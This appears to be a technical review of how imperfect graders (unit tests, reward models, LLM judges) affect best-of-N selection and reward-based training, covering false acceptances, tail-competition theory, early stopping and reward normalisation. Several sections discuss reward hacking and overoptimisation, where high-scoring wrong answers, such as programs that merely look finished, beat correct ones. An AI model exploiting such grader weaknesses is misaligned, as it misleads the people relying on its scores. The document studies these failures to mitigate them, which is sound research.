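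Unlike best-of-N, an accept-or-reject grader can reject every candidate. But as N grows, it becomes more likely to accept at least one wrong answer. If all 100 candidates are wrong and the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability a = 0.01, at least one passes with probability 63 percent. If a is 0.1, at least one almost certainly passes.

All of these figures assume that candidates for the same prompt are independent. Real samples often repeat the same mistake, and a grader that accepts one copy will probably accept the others. Iyengar's formula leaves this out, and he warns that its predictions may be inaccurate as a result, especially when N is large.

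### Answers that pass only after many failures

If the base rate for a prompt is known, an answer that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. But the base rate is usually unknown, and forty-nine rejections are evidence that the problem is hard for this model and its base rate is low, which makes the one answer that passed more likely to be a false acceptance.

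Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove that this suspicion should grow with every failed attempt. They assume that the grader never rejects a correct answer and that, before sampling, every base rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The pass rate s = p + (1 − p)a is then equally likely to lie anywhere between a and 1. Seeing exactly one pass in N attempts has a likelihood proportional to s(1 − s)^(N−1), and for a given s, a passing answer is wrong with probability a(1 − s)/((1 − a)s). Averaging over s gives

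(a/(1 − a)) × ∫(1 − s)^N ds / ∫s(1 − s)^(N−1) ds,

with both integrals running from a to 1, and this simplifies to aN/(1 + aN). For a false acceptance rate of 0.1, an answer that passes at the first attempt is wrong with probability 9 percent. If the first pass comes at the tenth attempt, the probability is 50 percent, and at the hundredth it is 91 percent.

Rao and colleagues also checked this with human readers. The language model Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers to each math problem, and an automatic rule compared the final answers with a reference. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing answer. They excluded problems from the two later groups if any earlier attempt had passed. Three people with mathematics PhDs then judged 100 passing answers from each group, without knowing which group an answer came from.

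| Attempts needed | Passing answers that people judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28 and 49 percent is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 28 and 35 percent could be. The formula gives a rise of similar size, although the groups don't fit its assumptions exactly. If a is 0.15, it predicts 23 percent for two attempts, 31 to 38 percent for three or four, and 43 to 55 percent for five to eight.

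Nearly all these answers matched the reference, so many of the "wrong" ones probably reached the right result by bad reasoning. Two language models repeated the check on 1,000 answers per group, instructed to fail any answer whose reasoning had a serious gap. The same rise appeared, but the models rejected far fewer answers, at most 24 percent in the last group. Each answer had only one human reader, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from lenient models rather than strict readers.

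In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the reference answers with a false answer, "0", and counted how often Llama-3.1-8B produced an answer that matched the false reference. It did so in 4.3 percent of cases with two samples per problem and in 28.1 percent with sixteen. With more samples, the model is therefore more likely to produce a wrong answer that the grader accepts.

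The evidence that these answers do much harm in training is weaker. Llama's average accuracy was 21.7 percent after training on data from two samples per problem and 20.7 percent after training on data from sixteen, a drop that Rao and colleagues attribute to lucky guesses. But when they fixed the training set at 5,000 pairs, accuracy was 21.3 or 21.4 percent for every number of samples they tried.

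### Unit tests and the cost of a wrong answer

Much of this work goes back to *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). At the time, some researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by resampling until its answer passed a check. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the check and much larger test suites to decide which programs were correct. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off their decimals, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

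Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suites more often. For some models, a passing program was less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's first attempt, so those models could not match GPT-4o however many samples they drew. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The ceiling on accuracy therefore depends on the task, and a benchmark average can hide tasks where passing is weak evidence that a program is correct.

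Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer does damage. They assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, −c to a wrong one, and 0 to no answer, with no penalty for sampling. If a passing program is correct with probability q, returning it has an average value of q − (1 − q)c, which is positive only when q is greater than c/(1 + c). Because q falls with each failed attempt, at some point it is better to give up.

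One theoretical model, with numbers taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, divides tasks into easy and hard. Easy tasks make up 58 percent of the total. The language model solves them with probability 0.87 per attempt and hard ones with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes at the first attempt is therefore correct with probability 84 percent. If the first pass comes at the second attempt, the probability is 58 percent. At the third it is 42 percent, and for later attempts it approaches 37 percent. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a passing program is worth accepting only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be correct, so the best policy is to stop after two attempts. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the threshold rises to 91 percent, and it is better not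 to try at all.

Real samples gave similar results. With a cost of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. At lower costs, the best number depended on the model. For Code Llama, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose only slowly with the number of attempts, and many more attempts were worthwhile.

Iyengar has since reanalysed the same programs and found that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass the tests. The share that pass rises from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues had measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. The results seem to contradict each other because both papers call their measure a false positive rate.

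The two findings are compatible. Suppose a weak model writes 100 correct programs and 900 wrong ones, and 1.5 percent of the wrong ones pass. About 12 percent of its passing programs are then wrong. Now suppose a strong model writes 900 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, and 31 percent of the wrong ones pass. Only about 3 percent of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but each one is much more likely to pass the tests. A false acceptance rate measured on one model's answers can therefore be far too low for a stronger model.

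Adjusting the threshold removes this problem for reward models, at least in Iyengar's data, but unit tests have no threshold to adjust. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong math answers from a 70-billion-parameter model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. When he set a separate threshold for each of the two models, so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models did so.

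### Judging the same candidate several times

A language model acting as a judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, so a developer can ask it several times and go with the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority of three judgements from the grader with a = b = 0.1 accepts a wrong answer with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. In the running example, this raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 32 to 65 percent, and using nine judgements raises it to 98 percent.

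If one wrong answer in ten always passes, one correct answer in ten always fails, and the rest are always judged correctly, both error rates are still 0.1. But judging an answer again gives the same result, so the share of accepted answers that are correct stays at 32 percent however many times the developer repeats the judgement.

Taking the majority of repeated judgements can also lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. Iyengar gives each candidate its own probability of passing a single judgement. As the number of judgements grows, the majority accepts almost every candidate whose probability is above one half and rejects almost every one below it. In one of his examples, 60 percent of wrong answers pass a judgement with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.05, while 90 percent of correct answers always pass and 10 percent never do. With these probabilities, a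 single judgement accepts about 45 of the 95 wrong candidates in the running example, and a majority of very many judgements accepts 57. Both methods accept 4.5 correct candidates, so the share of accepted answers that are correct drops from 9.2 to 7.3 percent.

A majority vote can accept more wrong answers and still raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. If every correct answer passed a single judgement with probability 0.6, the majority would accept all 5 correct candidates instead of 3, and the share would rise from 6.3 to 8.1 percent. Iyengar proves that a majority vote lowers the share exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers.

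He tested this with eight language-model judges and answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, counting the verdict of a randomly chosen judge as one judgement. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Going from one judgement to nine raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, a factor of 1.05, and that of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, a factor of 1.03. The condition for harm therefore held for the pooled rates, and for 61 percent of the individual problems. The extra judgements mainly wasted money on these problems, since overall success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points.

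On the science questions of GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Nine judgements cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. But the same budget could have gone to more candidates. When a judgement used as much of the budget as a new candidate, always asking for nine left success 3.8 points below the best split between judgements and candidates, while never asking for more than one left it 2.6 points below.

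## Picking the highest score when wrong answers crowd the top

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, with no acceptance threshold. Ignoring ties, it succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one, so the other 98 scores in the running example don't affect the outcome.

### The running example with bell-curve scores

Suppose the 95 wrong scores come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the 5 correct scores come from the same curve shifted up by 1. This grader has a pairwise accuracy of 76 percent. On average, the highest of the 5 correct scores is about 2.2, and the highest of the 95 wrong scores is about 2.5. Wrong answers score lower on average, but there are nineteen times as many of them, so one usually scores far above their mean.

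Write φ for the density of the standard bell curve and Φ for the share of the curve below a given point. The probability that a correct answer wins is

∫ 5φ(s − 1)Φ(s − 1)⁴ × Φ(s)⁹⁵ ds ≈ 0.334.

The first part is the density of the best correct score at s, since any of the five correct answers can be the best and the other four must score below it. The last factor is the probability that all 95 wrong answers score below s. So best-of-100 returns a correct answer about one time in three. A random pick is correct 5 percent of the time, so the grader helps a great deal, but most of the answers it selects are still wrong.

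Best-of-100 improves quickly as the grader gets better. If the gap between the means is 1.5, pairwise accuracy is 86 percent and best-of-100 succeeds 58 percent of the time. With a gap of 2, the figures are 92 and 80 percent.

### Earlier evidence that selection stalls

Cobbe and colleagues chose among 100 solutions in 2021. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) went up to 10,000. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered problems from MATH, and the share it solved at least once rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.44 percent with 10,000. When majority vote or a reward model chose the final answers, the largest gain over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. These methods therefore failed to pick a correct answer for most of the newly solved problems.

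Selection can also get worse with more optimisation, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges and optimised answers against a weaker one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), summarise the finding that the gold reward first rose with the square root of K and then fell. K is the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For best-of-N, K is log N − (N − 1)/N, with natural logarithms, so it is 3.6 for 100 samples and only 8.2 for 10,000.

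Aouad and colleagues add the amount of training data to this picture. In their mathematical model, answers have bell-curve rewards with standard deviation σ, and a grader learns from M comparisons. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain over an unselected answer is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the second term, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling. More data raises it only slowly. If p is 1, going from 10,000 to 100 million comparisons raises the data limit by only about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues also trained graders with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and a formula of this shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in results. That larger model is itself a learned grader, so the close fit is little evidence about correctness. The bound also doesn't explain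 why results sometimes fall.

### A contest between two tails

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the fall by comparing the upper tails of the correct and wrong scores. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of m scores is roughly

μ + σ√(2 log m).

The approximation is crude, giving 3.03 for the highest of 100 scores from a standard normal distribution when the true average maximum is 2.51. But it shows that the mean contributes the same amount however many samples there are, while the spread contributes more as samples are added. If wrong answers have more widely spread scores than correct ones, the best wrong score will eventually overtake the best correct score, however large the gap between the means.

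The first few samples follow a different rule. With base rate p and pairwise accuracy q, best-of-2 succeeds if both answers are correct, or if exactly one is correct and it scores higher. The probability of success is p² + 2p(1 − p)q. The gain over a single sample, which succeeds with probability p, is p(1 − p)(2q − 1), and this is positive whenever q is above one half. Pairwise accuracy therefore determines whether a second sample helps, and the score spreads determine what happens as the number of samples grows large, which gives four possible patterns.

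| Pairwise accuracy | Answers with the wider spread of scores | Success rate as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Below 50% | Correct | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Above 50% | Wrong | Rises at first, then falls towards 0% |
| Below 50% | Wrong | Falls towards 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the highest-scoring answer eventually comes from the group with the higher mean. Yano and colleagues simulated all four cases with base rates from 5 to 50 percent, and the curves had the predicted shapes.

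The next table compares two graders at a base rate of 5 percent. The first, from the running example, has a gap of 1 between the means and a standard deviation of 1 for both correct and wrong answers. The second has a gap of 1.5, but its scores for wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Grader | Pairwise accuracy | 1 correct in 20 | 5 correct in 100 | 50 correct in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
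| Gap 1, equal spreads | 76% | 23% | 33% | 51% |
| Gap 1.5, wider wrong scores | 80% | 16% | 12% | 5.5% |

The second grader looks better on a pairwise test, but with a thousand samples it is hardly better than picking at random.

Even with the first grader, results improve slowly as N grows. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect grader, it shrinks more slowly than that. If the scores of correct answers are more spread out than those of wrong answers, the chance of failure shrinks roughly as a power of N. If the spreads are equal, the more exact calculation in the paper's appendix implies that it shrinks more slowly than any power of N.

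### The crossover point and the base rate

Yano and colleagues estimate where wrong answers catch up by setting the two approximate maxima equal. Write μ_c and σ_c for the mean and standard deviation of the correct scores, and μ_w and σ_w for those of the wrong scores. If both groups have about n members, the condition is

μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives the crossover

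n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For a gap of 1.5 and standard deviations of 1 for the correct scores and 1.5 for the wrong ones, n* is e^4.5, or about 90. If the standard deviation of the wrong scores is 1.25 instead, n* is about 66 million, and if it is 2, n* is about 3. A developer would therefore need to know the standard deviations precisely to get a useful number.

The simple formula also ignores the base rate. Of n samples, about np are correct and n(1 − p) are wrong, so a more accurate condition is

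μ_c + σ_c√(2 log(np)) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log(n(1 − p))).

Keeping the gap at 1.5 and the spreads at 1 and 1.5, the point where the wrong answers finally overtake moves a long way.

| Base rate | Crossover |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 1,400 samples |
| 50% | 180 samples |
| 40% | about 62 samples |
| 30% | about 13 samples |
| below about 29% | none |

When 50 percent of samples are correct, the equation gives 180 samples, twice the simple estimate, because it takes that many to get 90 correct and 90 wrong. When 5 percent are correct, as in the running example, the simple formula still gives 90, but the equation has no solution because the approximate best wrong score is higher than the best correct score for every n.

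A grader can still be useful without a crossover. The second grader in the earlier table has these settings, and it still found a correct answer 16 percent of the time with one correct candidate in 20. The crossover marks where the two best scores are about equal, and the success rate can peak well before that. The same grader succeeds 78 percent of the time when five of ten candidates are correct, but only 65 percent of the time when 90 of 180 are. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale rather than the exact best number of samples, though the two were close in their simulations.

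### Correctness at each level of the ranking

Bell curves are an assumption. *Whether or Where?* starts from a formula that holds for any continuous distribution of scores. Replace each score by its quantile u, the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. Let Q(u) be the probability that an answer at quantile u is correct. All N samples fall below u with probability u^N, so the quantile of the winner has density Nu^(N−1). The success rate of best-of-N is therefore

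V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. As N grows, the weight Nu^(N−1) piles up near 1. With 100 samples, the winner comes from the top 1 percent of the distribution 63 percent of the time.

Suppose that 3 percent of answers in the bottom 90 percent of scores are correct, 25 percent in the next 9 percent, and 5 percent in the top 1 percent. Then 5 percent of all answers are correct.

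| N | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 25 | 19% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% |

If 25 percent of the answers in the top 1 percent were also correct, the success rate would rise to 25 percent and stay there. But pairwise accuracy would rise only from 69 to 70 percent, because few pairs include a top-scoring answer.

*Whether or Where?* proves that the success rate can't change direction more often than Q does. If correctness never falls as the score rises, more samples never hurt. If Q has a single peak, so does the success rate, and it is safe to stop as soon as one more sample brings no gain. These results hold because an extra sample changes the result only when it outscores the current winner, and its effect then depends on how correctness changes between the old winner's quantile and the new one's.

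### Light-tailed, heavy-tailed and unequal errors

Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends on the grader's errors. *Whether or Where?* treats a score as the answer's true value plus an error. If correct answers have a true value of 1 and wrong ones 0, an answer that scores s is either correct with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The odds that it is correct are the base-rate odds times the error density at s − 1, divided by the error density at s.

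With bell-curve errors of standard deviation 1, this ratio is e^(s − 0.5), which grows without limit as the score s rises. A wrong answer needs a larger error than a correct one to reach the same score, and large errors become rare so quickly that an extreme score is strong evidence of correctness. Laplace errors become rare at a constant rate, so with scale 1 the ratio is e for every score above 1, and a score of 20 is no better evidence than a score of 2.

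Large errors become rare much more slowly when the errors are heavy-tailed, as in a Student's t distribution, than when they are light-tailed. An error of 20 is almost as likely as an error of 19, and the ratio of the two likelihoods gets closer to 1 for larger errors one point apart. An extreme score is therefore almost no evidence that an answer is correct, and as N grows, best-of-N eventually does no better than a random pick. If it does better than that with fewer samples, some finite N is best.

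The worst case is when wrong answers have larger scoring errors than correct ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, nearly all extreme scores then belong to wrong answers, and best-of-N does worse than random selection. Yano and colleagues describe this same case, so the two theories give the same result here.

The next table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is correct when 5 percent of all answers are correct. The t distribution has three degrees of freedom. In the last row, errors have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones.

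| Errors | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 19% | 39% | 83% | almost 100% |
| Laplace | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Heavy-tailed (t) | 14% | 13% | 10% | 6% |
| Bell curve, wider for wrong answers | 10% | 7% | 0.7% | almost 0% |

*Whether or Where?* proves that if even a tiny share of errors comes from a heavy-tailed distribution, the success rate eventually falls back to the base rate. A smaller share only delays this.

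The decline can start too late for an experiment to show it. In simulations with up to 512 samples, the success rate clearly declined in all 24 runs with the four heaviest-tailed t distributions. A t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is close to a bell curve, showed no such decline, although in theory its success rate must also fall eventually. Raising the correlation between scores and true values also postponed the decline. For the heaviest tail, the best number of samples rose from 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to 32 at 0.95.

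### How often real graders decline

The two papers seem to disagree about how common the danger is. Yano and colleagues took the pools from *Large Language Monkeys*, which hold 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, and scored every answer with six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2. They summarize the scores for three combinations of test and language model, which makes 18 cases across the six reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, but wrong answers had the wider spread in 16. In a separate count of individual problems, 71 percent showed both patterns. If scores followed bell curves, best-of-N would fail on all of these problems once N was large enough.

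*Whether or Where?* finds few cases in which the success rate falls as a reward model chooses from more answers. It tests 13 reward models on five tasks, for 65 combinations, using PPE, the public benchmark with 32 answers per prompt. The four highest-scoring answers to each prompt were correct less often than the prompt's average answer in only six combinations, all on the programming test MBPP Plus. Eurus-RM-7B was the only reward model with a statistically clear peak followed by a decline. Its success rate was highest with two samples and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at 32. Three other reward models clearly lowered the success rate from the second sample on, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

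Pool size accounts for part of the difference. If two graders differ only on the top 1 in 10,000 of scores, their success rates can differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points with 32 samples, but by up to about 63 points with 10,000. *Whether or Where?* proves that results from a pool of any given size can't rule out a decline in success rate with larger pools.

But the larger pools don't show a general decline either. Yano and colleagues tabulate overall success rates for four of the reward models, and all four were still rising at 8,192 samples. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 33.5 percent with 32 samples to 39.5 percent with 8,192. It fell only on a subset of problems that Yano and colleagues had picked out as cases of reward hacking, from 15.7 to 4.9 percent. We should expect a sharp fall in a group chosen that way. Most draws of 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000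 also include the same few top-scoring candidates, so a single high-scoring wrong answer can decide the result for a problem. *Whether or Where?* reports averages over many prompts, where gains on other problems would mask such cases.

A wide spread is also weaker evidence of danger than the bell-curve theory suggests, because spread measures the whole distribution and best-of-N uses only the top. In 12 of the 16 cases with wider wrong scores, the lower tail of those scores was longer than the upper one, so the extra width came at least partly from very bad answers, which best-of-N never picks. The scores also generally don't fit bell curves well. For the four Skywork models, the wrong scores on MATH answers from the language model Pythia-12B passed a statistical test for a bell curve on only 9 to 45 percent of problems.

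The choice of reward model matters at least as much. The six failures on MBPP Plus came from older reward models whose pairwise accuracy on that test was between 39 and 54 percent. These models were poor at ranking programs in general, which is enough to explain their results without a subtle flaw specific to the highest scores. The wrong programs they scored highest were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse without errors, so they looked finished.

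*Whether or Where?* also used pools of 256 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated for problems from MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Three of the four graders came from the newer Skywork-V2 series. When the graders were given both the question and the answer, none of the eight combinations of grader and problem set showed a statistically clear decline.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B appears in both papers, with consistent results. Of the six graders Yano and colleagues tested, it was the only one whose scores on MATH spread more widely for correct answers than for wrong ones, and this held for answers from both language models. In the pools of 256, it was the only grader whose success rate on MATH-500 was highest with all 256 samples. On GSM8K, where its scores spread more widely for wrong answers, its success rate peaked at 24 samples, although the later drop was too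 small to distinguish from chance. This comparison covers one grader and uses answers from different language models, so it only suggests that the spreads are informative.

The base rate of correct answers may matter too. PPE filters out most of the hardest prompts, whereas the pools of 10,000 include answers from weak models such as Pythia-12B, which rarely solve hard problems. According to the crossover equation, wrong answers overtake correct ones earliest when correct answers are rare. Neither paper changes the base rate while keeping the grader and the problems the same, so neither tests this directly.

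### Early stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues use the crossover formula to decide when to stop sampling, without needing correctness labels. After each new score, a program fits two bell curves to all the scores for the prompt so far. It treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the wrong-answer curve is wider, the program computes n* and stops once it has drawn that many samples, with a minimum of 32. It then returns the highest-scoring candidate.

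The table gives success rates for a budget of 8,192 samples. "Declining problems" are those that Yano and colleagues identified as cases of reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems, full budget | All problems, early stopping | Declining problems, full budget | Declining problems, early stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
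| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule's main benefit is that it uses less compute. Overall accuracy barely changes for the three Skywork models and rises by 0.7 points for the fourth model. On the declining problems, the rule recovers only part of the lost accuracy. With the Skywork 8B model, simply taking 32 samples would have given 15.7 percent accuracy on those problems, but would have lowered accuracy on the full set by about six points.

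The rule assumes that one fitted curve matches the correct answers and the other matches the wrong ones. Yano and colleagues checked part of this assumption using the true labels and found that correct answers had the higher mean on 89 percent of problems. That check doesn't show that the program finds the right two groups without labels. If only five of 100 answers are correct, their scores may be too few to form a separate curve, and the program might instead divide the wrong answers into plausible and implausible ones. If every candidate is wrong, it still fits two curves. The program also uses the simple formula for n*, because Yano and colleagues found that including the base rate barely changed accuracy. But the base rate matters most when correct answers are rare, so that finding may not hold for prompts like the running example.

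### A budget cap tested on held-out prompts

*Whether or Where?* tests a method that uses labelled answers to choose how many samples to use. The researchers split each task's prompts in half and used one half to check whether the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were correct less often than average. If so, they chose the number of samples that worked best on that half, from eight options between 1 and 32. Otherwise, they kept all 32. They then measured the success rate on the other half and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

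On the six combinations with a bad top four, the cap raised the success rate by an average of 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32 (95 percent confidence interval 5.2 to 13.8). Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was only 0.85 points because the cap rarely applied. A softer rule, which picks at random but favours high-scoring candidates, gained almost as much on those six combinations.

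For four of these six graders, the best cap on the number of samples was one, which means returning a random answer without using the grader at all. Ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as the top-four check did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the top-four check scored 0.983 and pairwise accuracy scored 0.972. The difference is well within the margin of error, because a cap clearly helped in only 9 of the 130 tests.

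The cap also depends on which language model writes the answers. On MBPP Plus, the four answers that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the programs, but 12.7 points less often than average when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them. A developer who changes the answering model would need to label new answers and choose the cap again.

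## Reading a score against other answers to the same prompt

Capping the number of samples doesn't change the grader's scores. Developers can also normalise the scores by comparing each one with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The scores of those other answers form the reference distribution, and the model that writes them, together with its sampling settings, is the reference policy. All scores for one prompt include the same arbitrary constant, which the comparison removes.

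### Four normalisations on one set of scores

Suppose a grader has scored five reference answers to each of two prompts. The scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for prompt A, and 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 for prompt B. A new answer with raw score r can then get any of these normalised scores:

- The centred score is r − m, where m is the mean of the reference scores (2 for A and 6 for B).
- The z-score is (r − m)/s, where s is the standard deviation of the reference scores (1.41 for A and 0.71 for B).
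- The quantile score is the share of reference scores that are no higher than r.
- The log-sigmoid score is log sigmoid(r − t), where t is a reference value that stands for a good answer. Here t is the second-highest reference score (3 for A and 6.5 for B).

The table applies all four to two new candidates for each prompt.

| Candidate | Raw | Centred | z-score | Quantile | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
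| A1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.8 | −0.47 |
| A2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.4 | −1.70 |
| B1 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.8 | −0.55 |
| B2 | 5.2 | −0.8 | −1.13 | 0.2 | −1.54 |

A1 scores higher than A2, and B1 higher than B2, in every column. For a given prompt, m, s and t are the same for all candidates, and none of the formulas gives a higher raw score a lower normalised score, so this kind of normalisation can't reorder one prompt's candidates under a single grader. At most, it can make two of them tie. For example, a third answer to prompt A with a raw score of 3.9 would get the same quantile as A1.

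The order across prompts does change. A developer who keeps three of the four answers would drop A2 when using raw or log-sigmoid scores, and B2 when using any of the other scores.

Normalising also changes how strongly training favours one answer over another. Under the penalised objective described earlier, the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one grows by a factor of e^(difference in score/β). The next table gives this factor for β = 1.

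| | Raw | Centred | z-score | Quantile | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 relative to A2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| B1 relative to B2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

A developer can raise or lower a whole column by changing β, so only the comparison between the two rows matters. Centring has no effect here. Dividing by the spread makes the push stronger for prompt B than for prompt A, because B's reference scores are closer together.

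### A reward for beating a reference answer

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the log-sigmoid score from a definition of what training should achieve. The trained model should write answers as the starting model would if only its good ones were kept. By Bayes' rule, an answer's new probability is then proportional to its old probability times P(good), the probability that it is good. Training with a penalty of weight β makes the new probability proportional to the old one times e^(u/β), where u is the reward. With β = 1, the two agree if u = log P(good).

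Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is sigmoid(r − t), where r is the answer's score and t is the reference answer's score. They use the log of this probability, log sigmoid(r − t), as the reward.

The log-sigmoid reward rises almost one for one with the raw score far below the reference value and levels off towards zero above it. Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Training on raw scores raises the second answer's probability relative to the first by a factor of about ten, although few graders could reliably tell such answers apart. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

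Log-sigmoid scores limit the damage from a decoy with an extreme score but don't remove it. If a decoy scores 5 above the reference value and a correct answer scores 1 above it, raw scores favour the decoy by a factor of 55 and log-sigmoid scores by a factor of 1.36.

For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model, estimated the 85th percentile of their scores, and used it as the reference value. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". The helpfulness reference is relative to the model's own answers, so if all 64 are wrong, an answer counts as "good" if it scores higher than 85 percent of them.

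The log-sigmoid also gives a way to combine graders. If the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, the probability that an answer is good on both counts is the product of the two probabilities. The log of a product is a sum, so adding the two log-sigmoid scores rewards answers that are good on both counts. Suppose one answer beats both references with probability 0.9, and another beats them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores, measured from the references, have the same sum. The transformed scores favour the first answer, because its probability of beating both references is 0.81, about 1.8 times the second's 0.4455.

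When more than one grader scores a prompt's candidate answers, normalising each grader's scores can change how the answers rank. The change comes from dividing by the standard deviation, since centring shifts every answer's total by the same amount. Suppose one grader's scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the other's 0.5. An answer with scores of 10 and 1 has a higher raw total than one with scores of 8 and 2. Dividing each score by its grader's standard deviation changes the totals to 4 and 5.6, so the second answer ranks higher.

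In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed rewards gave higher win rates than the raw ones for the same drift from the starting model. With the raw sum, quality eventually fell as the model drifted further. One of the two evaluators was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the grader, so a plausible wrong answer that both reward models scored highly would have counted as an improvement.

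### Quantiles as training rewards

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use quantiles instead. For each training prompt, they sample 100 answers from the reference policy and score them. A new answer's quantile is the share of these 100 that it outscores, with ties counted as half. This removes more than centring does, because applying any strictly increasing function to the raw scores leaves the quantiles unchanged. If there are no ties, the reference policy's own answers have quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt.

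With probability at least 1 − δ, the quantiles estimated from K reference answers are all within √(log(2/δ)/(2K)) of their true values. For 100 references and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.14. Estimates near the top are usually closer than that, but any answer that beats all 100 references scores 1, whether it is in the top 1 percent or the top 0.01 percent.

Balashankar and colleagues then adapt the reward to how people will use the trained model. If a product will return the best of four answers, training should aim for at least one excellent answer in four tries rather than a good answer on every try. They therefore replace the quantile u with e^(tu) and find that t = 10 works well for best-of-4. Going from the 90th to the 99th percentile then adds about 55 (e⁴) times as much reward as going from the 50th to the 59th. Because quantiles have the same distribution on every prompt, the researchers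 can choose t by calculation before training.

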